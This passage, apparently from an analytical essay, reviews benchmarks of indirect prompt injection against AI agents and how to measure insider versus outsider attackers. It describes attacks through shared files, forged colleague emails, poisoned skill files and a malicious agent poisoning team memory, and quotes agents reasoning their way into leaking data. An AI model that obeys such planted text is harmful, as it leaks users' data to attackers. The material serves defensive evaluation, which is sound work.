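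If this holds for other models, permission to create a file in a shared folder may be more useful to an attacker than permission to edit Dana's planning document. A company that carefully controls who can edit its important files, but lets every guest add new ones, would then be restricting the permission that is less useful to an attacker.

Attackers may also be able to hide such files from most people while still reaching an agent, as with the empty channel in Slack. In a small test with two models and ten cases each, using filenames that made the attack files hidden reduced the models' exposure to them from 100% to 80% for one model and 90% for the other. The overall success rates, 20% and 40%, didn't change.

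### Leaks to coworkers

Yang and colleagues also compared their attacks by where the information went. External leaks used email, chat messages or web links. Internal leaks put the information where a coworker without permission could find it, such as a shared folder or calendar entry. An appendix gives the results for three models.

| Model | When the text was planted | Leaks outside | Leaks to coworkers |
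|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | In advance | 1 of 14 | 15 of 16 |
| | While the agent worked | 0 of 14 | 14 of 16 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | In advance | 9 of 14 | 16 of 16 |
| | While the agent worked | 4 of 14 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | In advance | 3 of 14 | 12 of 16 |
| | While the agent worked | 0 of 14 | 7 of 16 |

In total, the external attacks succeeded in 17 of 84 runs (20%) and the internal ones in 79 of 96 (82%). How often the models read the attacks doesn't explain the gap. When someone planted text while GPT-5.6 Terra was working, the model followed none of the ten external attacks it read and seven of the nine internal ones.

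The agents' recorded reasoning suggests why. Asked to save a client's code in a shared folder, DeepSeek V4 Flash called this a harmless file operation and wrote, "There's no exfiltration." On the same underlying task, it refused to email the user's request to an outside address because of the risk of data theft. GLM 5.3 Flash treated a calendar entry containing details of the task as ordinary scheduling. The agents seem to have learned that sending data to a stranger is suspicious, but saving a file is routine for them, and they didn't check who else could open the folder.

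A filter on outgoing mail wouldn't catch these internal leaks. FIDES's reader labels could, provided that the check covered the folder's permissions.

But the comparison isn't entirely fair. The internal attacks often targeted facts that the researchers had added to the user's own request, such as the client's number of employees, and DeepSeek treated their presence as a sign that the user wanted them saved. The internal goals also tended to be simpler, since writing a short file takes fewer steps than finding a mail tool and sending an attachment. Leaking some of the facts, such as the client's country, would do little harm, although leaking others, such as a passphrase, could do a lot.

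The appendix figures also differ from the main results. For example, the appendix implies that text planted in advance succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash in 16 of 30 cases, but the main table gives 27%, or 8 of 30. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The figures may come from separate runs, which would mean that results vary a good deal between runs. The gap between internal and external leaks is probably too large to be chance, but the exact percentages are less certain.

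### The missing outsider

Yang and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The 180 attacks also reuse the same 15 tasks. Three models never followed instructions planted in advance, so the test can't measure how much stronger an attack those models could resist.

The benchmark's biggest limitation for the question of prior access, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that it has no matching outsider for comparison. Nobody tested whether the success rate would fall if the same instructions reached the same agents from an outside address or a public web page. The 23% rate for planted text therefore shows what an insider could achieve in these offices, but not how much of it depended on being an insider.

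Some of the attacks may not have required a foothold inside the company, because the planted text sometimes arrived by email or as a calendar event, and many companies accept both from strangers. In a small test with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which used five cases for each channel, planted text succeeded in 60% to 80% of cases when it was in emails, chats or calendar entries, and in 20% to 40% when it was in files.

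### A skill file, an email and a web page

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) came closer to comparing kinds of access. The benchmark has 120 scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each attack reaches the agent through a skill file in the user's workspace, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. The conversations usually run 64 turns, and the attack arrives after more than 40 turns of normal work.

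The three routes correspond roughly to different footholds, and the web page requires none. To change a skill file, an attacker needs access to the user's workspace or has to persuade the user to install a poisoned skill. To send the trusted email, an attacker has to be a colleague, use a stolen account or forge an address that gets past the mail system.

| Agent software and model | Skill file | Email | Web page |
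|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V3 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Nanobot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| NemoClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |

For all five models on OpenClaw, attacks through skill files succeeded most often, followed by emails and then web pages. The average success rates were 75.5% for skill files, 60.5% for emails and 43% for web pages. Wei and colleagues report slightly different figures because they average over all seven rows, which counts Sonnet 4.6 three times.

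The order also depends on the software around the model. On Nanobot, a lighter agent framework, emails succeeded more often than skill files with the same model, while on NemoClaw the two succeeded equally often. Web pages came last in every row, so the evidence that outside text works less well is stronger than the evidence about which trusted route works best.

Part of the gap could reflect better-written emails rather than trust. The researchers wrote and refined the attacks for each route separately, so a web page and an email in the same scenario were worded differently. These models are also older than the ones in APEX-Harm, several of which resisted planted text completely.

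A smaller experiment, which changed fewer things at once, tested Sonnet 4.6 on eight cases in which an injected email asked for confidential data. Each case contained five marked pieces of information. When the workspace named the colleagues and the sender's address matched one of them, the agent leaked all 40 pieces. After the researchers replaced the names with job titles throughout the workspace, the agent leaked 19 in response to the same attack text.

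Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent treated the match between sender and colleague as proof of identity. If so, a stolen account has an advantage even without a formal source label, because the model gives more weight to a message with Marek's name on it. An outsider who could forge Marek's address might get the same benefit. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it covers one model and eight cases, and removing every name from an office changes more than the apparent sender.

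Rank mattered less than whether the request fitted the sender's job. In one finance scenario, the agent leaked data to someone posing as the treasurer, who would normally ask for it, but not to someone posing as the more senior chief financial officer. A colleague knows who normally makes such requests, and so would a thief who had read a stolen mailbox.

Another case, from ClawSafety, seems to contradict APEX-Harm's finding that attacks worked better in new files than in existing ones. Sonnet 4.6 ran a malicious script without rereading it when the script replaced one already in the workspace, but it inspected an equivalent script in a new file and refused to run it. The difference may be that APEX-Harm compared written instructions in documents, where the attacker's main difficulty was getting the agent to read and accept them. An agent can run a familiar script without reading it. That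 would make editing rights more valuable to an attacker for scripts than for documents, but the ClawSafety finding is a single case study.

### A malicious member of a team of agents

The insider can also be an AI agent. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (November 2026), Ahn and Chang tested teams of three agents that answer multiple-choice questions. Each agent answers, reads the others' answers and answers again, and the majority decides. When a team gets a question right, the system stores the whole discussion in a shared memory. The team later sees the stored discussions most similar to its current question.

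One of the three agents is malicious. It has the normal rights of a team member and can't write to the memory directly. The attack has three steps:

1. The malicious agent picks a future question and a wrong answer that it wants the team to give.
2. While the team works on an earlier, similar question, the agent helps it reach the right answer. It adds a false "correction" to its response and says that this applies only to the later question.
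3. The system stores the successful discussion, false correction included. When the later question comes up, the memory returns the discussion, and the malicious agent urges the others to apply it.

The table shows how often teams of agents running GPT-5.4 nano switched to the attacker's chosen wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly without an attack. The columns are three standard question sets. MMLU-Pro requires a lot of reasoning, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams.

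| What the malicious agent did | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the false claim directly, with nothing in memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Planted it in memory, then was absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Planted it in memory and then pointed to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The same claim was far more persuasive when agents remembered it as part of a past success than when one agent gave it as an opinion. One medical question asked which drug to avoid in a patient with heart disease. The honest agents rejected the false claim when the malicious agent made it directly. When the claim came from memory, one honest agent recognized the evidence for the right answer but still chose the wrong one.

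The test in the middle row resembles cleaning up after a stolen account. The researchers replaced the malicious agent with an honest one before the later question, but the planted text still changed up to 60% of the answers.

This study compares two kinds of access, both available to an insider. It doesn't test an outsider who plants the same claim through, say, a web page that the team reads. The attacker also knows the question in advance, which would be rare in an office. The agents only answer multiple-choice questions and don't send emails or open files. Ahn and Chang ran each condition once.

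A more selective memory system, G-Memory, reduced the success of the full attack to between 22% and 40%, largely because it returned the poisoned discussion less often. The researchers also added an auditing agent that reviewed the discussions afterwards for suspicious behavior. With the basic memory, this agent cut the attack's success from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on the medical questions. A false medical claim is hard to spot from a transcript unless the auditor already knows the right answer.

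## How to separate insider and outsider attacks in an evaluation

APEX-Harm tests insiders but has no matching outsiders, and AgentDojo mixes text from insiders and outsiders without recording who could have written it. To find out how much prior access matters, an evaluator has to test both kinds of attacker against the same agent and report a success rate for each.

### One rate for two kinds of attacker

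Suppose an agent obeys planted text in 5% of outsider cases and 40% of insider cases. These numbers are invented. The overall rate depends on how many cases of each kind the evaluator happened to include:

| Mix of cases | Outsider attacks that work | Insider attacks that work | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 outsider, 20 insider | 4 | 8 | 12% |
| 20 outsider, 80 insider | 1 | 32 | 33% |

Both rows describe the same agent, but a reader who saw the two overall rates in separate papers would probably conclude that one agent was much safer than the other.

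Pooling can also hide a difference between agents. A second invented agent fails in 10% of outsider cases and 20% of insider cases. On the first mix, 8 outsider attacks and 4 insider attacks work, so this agent also scores 12%. The first agent is the better choice for a public help desk, and the second for a company that worries mainly about stolen accounts.

Pooling different ways of using an agent has the same effect. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, attackers who get 15 attempts succeed 1.0% of the time overall. The rate is 4.1% when the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. For a company that wants the agent to operate desktop programs, the relevant rate is 4.1%.

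### Adding up the risk

Separate rates still don't tell Dana's company which attackers will cost it more, because strangers may try far more often than colleagues do. One way to estimate this is to multiply five quantities for each foothold and add up the results:

risk = sum over footholds of (attempts × write access × exposure × success once exposed × added harm)

- **Attempts** is the number of times a year that someone with this foothold tries to plant instructions.
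- **Write access** is the share of those attempts in which the attacker can put text somewhere the agent reads.
- **Exposure** is the share of planted texts that the agent actually reads.
- **Success once exposed** is the share of those texts that the agent obeys.
- **Added harm** is the average loss from a successful attack, beyond what the attacker could have done without the agent.

Benchmarks can measure how often an agent reaches the planted text (exposure) and how often the attack succeeds once it does. The attack success rate is the product of the two. Reporting them separately helps because an agent can score well just by never reaching the text. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but its runs stopped early at a spending limit, and the researchers warn against reading the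 figure as evidence of robustness.

Yang and colleagues measured exposure by searching the agent's tool output for the planted text. Because tools sometimes reformat text, they used a language model to check the runs without an exact match. Its judgments agreed with human judgments in 95% of 40 cases.

The other three quantities have to come mostly from elsewhere. A company can estimate write access from its own permission settings. Only the company can judge how much damage losing a file would do, since a benchmark can show only that the agent sent it. The number of attempts is the hardest to estimate, because nobody publishes figures on insider prompt injection and the data on stolen accounts are only a loose guide.

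Here is an example for Dana's company, again with invented numbers. The last row covers both disloyal employees and thieves.

| Foothold | Attempts a year | Write access | Exposure | Success once exposed | Added harm | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a stranger) | 100 | 90% | 50% | 5% | $4,000 | $9,000 |
| Guest | 2 | 50% | 50% | 20% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Member's account | 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 40% | $50,000 | $8,000 |

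Strangers succeed a little more than twice a year, and attackers with a member's account about once every six years. The expected losses are similar because the example assumes that someone who has read Marek's mail knows which payment to redirect, while a stranger's email usually gets less valuable information. An external mail filter that stopped half of the strangers' messages would save $4,500 a year but would not reduce the loss in the last row.

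The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If someone misuses a member's account once every ten years instead of once every two, the $8,000 falls to $1,600. The company would do better to calculate a range than to rely on the $18,000 total.

The company also has to decide what counts as one attempt. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, and the chance for a single attempt is 0.1%. If a stranger sends 15 versions of an email, the company could count them as 15 attempts at 0.1% each or as one campaign at 1.0%. Counting them as 15 attempts at 1.0% each would greatly exaggerate the risk.

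### The same message from three people

To measure how much the author's status matters, an evaluator can keep everything else the same:

1. Choose a task for the user and an injected text that would make sense from anyone. The text can't mention last week's meeting, for example.
2. Choose a place where a stranger, a guest and a colleague can all write. Email is the simplest.
3. Make three copies of the message that differ only in the sender's name and address, the sender's entry in the company directory, and any source label that the system bases on these.
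4. Run the task with each copy in a fresh environment, using the same model and settings. Run it once more without the injection.
5. Record whether the agent read the text and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

The insider and outsider attacks have to use the same wording, unlike those in *ClawSafety*, because wording can greatly change how often an attack works. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an experiment that kept a data-stealing command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. The researchers measured how far the model's internal activity treated the command as coming from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the command worked 2% of the time where this measure was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A change of phrasing could easily have a larger effect than the sender's status.

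A run without an injection shows what the agent would have done anyway. Nguyen and colleagues paired their attacks with such runs. Their automatic checks reported a successful attack in 1,022 runs that a language model judged harmless. In a sample of disagreements, the usual reason was that the agent had used a tool it needed for its real task, and that use matched the signs of an attack.

A language model that judges every run may miss some in which the agent complied with the attack. In a sample that people also labeled, Nguyen and colleagues' main judge missed 24 of 60 such runs. These errors could distort the comparison if insider attacks look more like routine work and are therefore easier to miss. It is safer to also inspect the mailboxes and files afterwards. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, checks whether the data reached the attacker's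 account.

The test doesn't need a fourth copy for someone who steals Marek's account, because the agent would see the same message from the same account. The evaluator can test differences in knowledge separately by giving some attackers details of Dana's work.

An attacker's existing access may also give them better places to plant an injection. To measure that advantage, the evaluator can run a second test in which each attacker uses the best place available to them. For example, the stranger might send an email, the guest might put a file in a shared channel and the colleague might edit the planning document. The first test isolates the effect of status, while the second measures the combined effect of status and access.

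Because the cases come in pairs, the evaluator can compare the results case by case. Suppose 100 invented cases turn out like this:

| | Colleague's copy works | Colleague's copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Stranger's copy works** | 4 | 1 |
| **Stranger's copy fails** | 36 | 59 |

The rates are still 40% and 5%, but the informative cases are the 37 in which the two copies had different results. In 36 of them, only the colleague's copy succeeded. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be if status made no difference. Nguyen and colleagues used it to compare two coding tools running the same model, GPT-4o-mini. They replayed 90 attacks that had worked in a simpler setup. In Claude Code, 22.2% worked, compared with 17.8% in Codex CLI, and the test found no detectable difference.

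### Requests the agent should carry out

An agent that ignores every message would get a perfect score on the matched test but be useless to Dana. The evaluation therefore also needs requests the agent should carry out.

Suppose Dana tells her assistant to deal with the requests in today's mail. A freelance designer, who is a guest in the company's workspace, is working with Marek on a brochure. A written policy could give these right answers:

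| Request in the message | From a stranger | From the designer | From Marek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the draft accounts to an outside address | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Send me the printing dates for the brochure | Refuse | Do it | Do it |
| Send me the office's postal address | Do it | Do it | Do it |

An agent that ignores everyone gets four of the nine cells right, and one that obeys everyone gets five. An agent that obeys anyone with an account in the workspace and ignores strangers gets six, the best total of the three, but it would send the draft accounts to anyone who stole a password. The evaluator should therefore report, for each sender, the share of forbidden requests that the agent carries out and, separately, the share of permitted requests that it carries out.

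Existing benchmarks usually measure whether the agent finishes the user's own task, which helps identify some overcautious agents. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 8.4% of the time, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without attacks to 52.6% with them. Defenses can also reduce task completion. Warning agents about injected instructions cut average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a harder set of cases, but one model, Gemma 3 12B, completed 16.9 percentage points fewer tasks.

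A good score on the user's task doesn't show how the agent treats messages from colleagues, though. If Dana asks only for a summary of her mail, an agent that would never act on anything Marek wrote can still get full marks.

### What to report for each case

Readers can sort an evaluation's results by prior access if the evaluator publishes six facts about each case. Here they are for two attacks on Dana's assistant:

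| Fact | Hidden text in a stranger's parking notice | Hidden text added to the planning document from Marek's account |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum foothold | None | Full member |
| Knowledge assumed | Dana's email address | Which document her assistant reads |
| Where the attacker can write | Dana's inbox | Shared documents, public channels, internal mail |
| Where the attacker can read | Only places outside the company | The same documents and channels, and Marek's mail |
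| Source label | Untrusted | Trusted |
| What the attacker could do without the agent | Email Dana | Read shared documents, but not the salary list |

The minimum foothold in the last column is full membership, even if the test involves a thief, because Marek could do the same thing himself. The evaluator can fill in the bottom row by signing in to the attacker's account and trying to reach the goal without the agent. If that works, the agent gave the attacker no extra capability.

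Knowledge needs its own row because it can greatly change an attack's success rate, and outsiders can have it too. *QueryIPI* (2025) presents an attack on five coding agents. Its average success rate was 20% without knowledge of an agent's standing instructions and 71% with a partial, publicly available version of them. The difference was largest for Trae, where the rate rose from 1% to 76%.

Other details, such as the names of the user and the model, matter less. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), an attacker who named both correctly succeeded 4.1% more often, from a base rate of 12.69%, while wrong guesses slightly reduced success. A stranger can often find out the user's name, so an evaluator who includes it in an attack should mention it in the report but not count it as inside knowledge.

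### What benchmarks and system cards already state

Several recent publications give some of these facts. The table shows what each says about the attacker and how it divides its main results.

| Source | Attacker's access | Attacker's knowledge | Main results divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (DTap) | The user, or a third party | No view of the agent's inner workings | User or third party, and field of work |
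| Nguyen and colleagues (INFUSE) | Can plant text in advance | Can't see the agent's standing instructions or the user's request | Model, task and type of harm |
| Chu's survey | External, semi-trusted or supply chain | Three levels, up to full access | No success rates of its own |
| Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 | Can put text in content the agent will process | In some tests, has practiced on the same scenarios | Kind of work and number of attempts |

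Chen and colleagues come closest to reporting two kinds of attacker separately. They tested agents on 1,998 attacks by a third party and 1,878 by the user. Which kind succeeded more often depended on the agent. An agent running GPT-5.5 on OpenClaw failed in 17.7% of third-party attacks and 28.9% of attacks by the user, while one running Gemini 3 Pro on Google's agent software failed in 55.7% and 47.9%, respectively.

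Dividing attackers into users and third parties doesn't separate insiders from outsiders. An employee who misuses his own assistant belongs in the user group, as would Bargury's attacker on Copilot. A colleague and a stranger who each plant text for Dana's assistant are both third parties.

DTap doesn't separate insider attacks from outsider attacks, but an evaluator could, because each case records where the attacker's text goes. The evaluator could label each place with the minimum access needed to write there. In one case, the attacker forges an email thread to suggest that the user has approved the release of customer data. A stranger could try this. In another, the attacker posts a link in a public Slack channel, then sends a direct message that appears to come from a colleague. This requires at least a guest account.

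Some attacks combine content planted in several places. One uses an email, a Slack message and a calendar note, each of which looks harmless alone, to trigger an unauthorized payment. A stranger can send the email and perhaps a calendar invitation, but posting the Slack message requires at least a guest account, so the whole attack does too.

The resulting rates would still describe strong attacks rather than typical ones, because Chen and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on a stand-in agent. If those attacks had been easier to find for some footholds than for others, that difference would affect the comparison.

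Nguyen and colleagues tag each injection with the channel through which the agent read it, such as a configuration file or an error message. They give examples of how text might get there, including a poisoned introduction to a public software project. The tags don't show who could have written the text. In a private project, usually only colleagues could edit the same kind of file.

The survey by Chu groups attackers into three broad categories by their position. External attackers have no access to the system but can put content where an agent may find it. Semi-trusted attackers have limited, legitimate access. Supply-chain attackers can tamper with the models, tools or other software that an agent is built from. These categories are a good start for a reporting scheme, but the semi-trusted category would include a guest in one channel, an employee of ten years and a malicious user of the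 agent itself.

Anthropic is most explicit about how much help the attacker gets. In one of its coding tests, an AI attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and got 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls the threat model for such tests "deliberately permissive" and says real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying. The card's general example is an email that an attacker could send to a thousand inboxes, so it concerns outsiders. Anthropic's published rates for coding and computer use don't show how the model would treat the same text from a colleague.

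One developer's report, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), does state a minimum foothold, without using that term. For its tests, the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded tasks by coding and personal agents, and allowed injections only in places that arbitrary malicious actors could reasonably reach. The results therefore concern attacks open to outsiders. A second set of cases, with injections in places that only guests or members can reach, would allow a comparison between insider and outsider attacks.

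### When a stranger becomes an insider

A critic could object that the line between insiders and outsiders is artificial because attackers cross it. In Costello's ServiceNow case, a low-privileged user became an administrator, and a stranger can start an email worm that later arrives under a colleague's name. Chu argues that dangerous attacks often pass through several parts of an agent system, such as a tool and then its memory, so no single defense monitors the whole attack.

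The minimum foothold describes what the attacker had before planting the first text, so it doesn't change during an attack. An evaluator can record it once, then record the access and source label that the attacker's text has gained by each later stage.

Suppose a stranger's email makes Dana's assistant post hidden instructions in a shared channel in 5% of attempts. Marek's assistant reads them as a message from Dana and obeys in 40% of those cases. The stranger therefore succeeds in 2% of attempts (0.05 × 0.40). An evaluator who tested only whether Marek's assistant obeys the posted instructions would report 40%, which is about right for a colleague who can post in the channel but twenty times too high for a stranger.

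The objection is stronger for attacks that unfold over a long time. A planted text might enter an agent's memory today and take effect weeks later, when the attacker's account no longer exists. Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting beyond a single session. Until evaluators run such tests, they can at least say whether the attacker needs to keep the foothold until the harm occurs.

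Some people also fall between the categories from the start, such as a supplier's employee who shares one Slack channel with Dana's company. An evaluator can call that person a guest or an outsider, as long as the report lists where they can read and write.

### Too few cases in each group

Dividing 100 cases among seven footholds would leave about 14 in each, which is too few for most purposes. Success rates from small groups can be misleading. A heat map in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) divides attacks by wording and goal, with four runs in each cell. One cell shows a success rate of 0% and another 100%, but by the Wilson interval, the true rate could be as high as 49% in the first and as low as 51% in the second.

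The number of cases an evaluator needs depends mostly on how much the insider and outsider success rates differ. In the invented example at the start of this section, 4 of 80 outsider attacks and 8 of 20 insider attacks worked. The 95% intervals run from 2% to 12% for outsiders and from 22% to 61% for insiders. These intervals don't overlap, so the insider rate is clearly higher, although its exact value is very uncertain.

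Smaller differences need far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly this many separate cases in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 5% and 40%, n is about 20. For 20% and 30%, it is about 290, or 580 runs in all.

Matched cases reduce the number of runs needed, because much of the variation in results comes from some tasks and texts being easier to exploit than others. Suppose the success rates are again 20% for the stranger and 30% for the colleague, with only the colleague's copy working in 12% of pairs and only the stranger's in 2%. About 110 pairs, or 220 runs, would be enough to detect the difference. More would be needed if the two copies had different outcomes more often.

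Evaluators can also record the exact foothold for every case but calculate rates only for outsiders, guests and insiders. With so few groups, each can have a useful number of cases, and other researchers can combine the detailed records later.

Repeating the same cases many times doesn't make up for having few of them. Anthropic's coding test made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. Anthropic reports that, without extra safeguards, 9.26% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The 8,000 attempts measure how the model does in those scenarios precisely, but they give a much rougher estimate of how it would do in others.

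Running the tests can be cheap. Yang and colleagues ran all 180 APEX-Harm cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash for $103.10 in about an hour and a half. At that price per run, 220 runs would cost about $126, although larger models cost more. Writing good cases takes much more effort. Chen and colleagues report about 16,000 hours of expert work on DTap. A matched test makes better use of that work, because the evaluator can turn one case into three by changing who sent the message.
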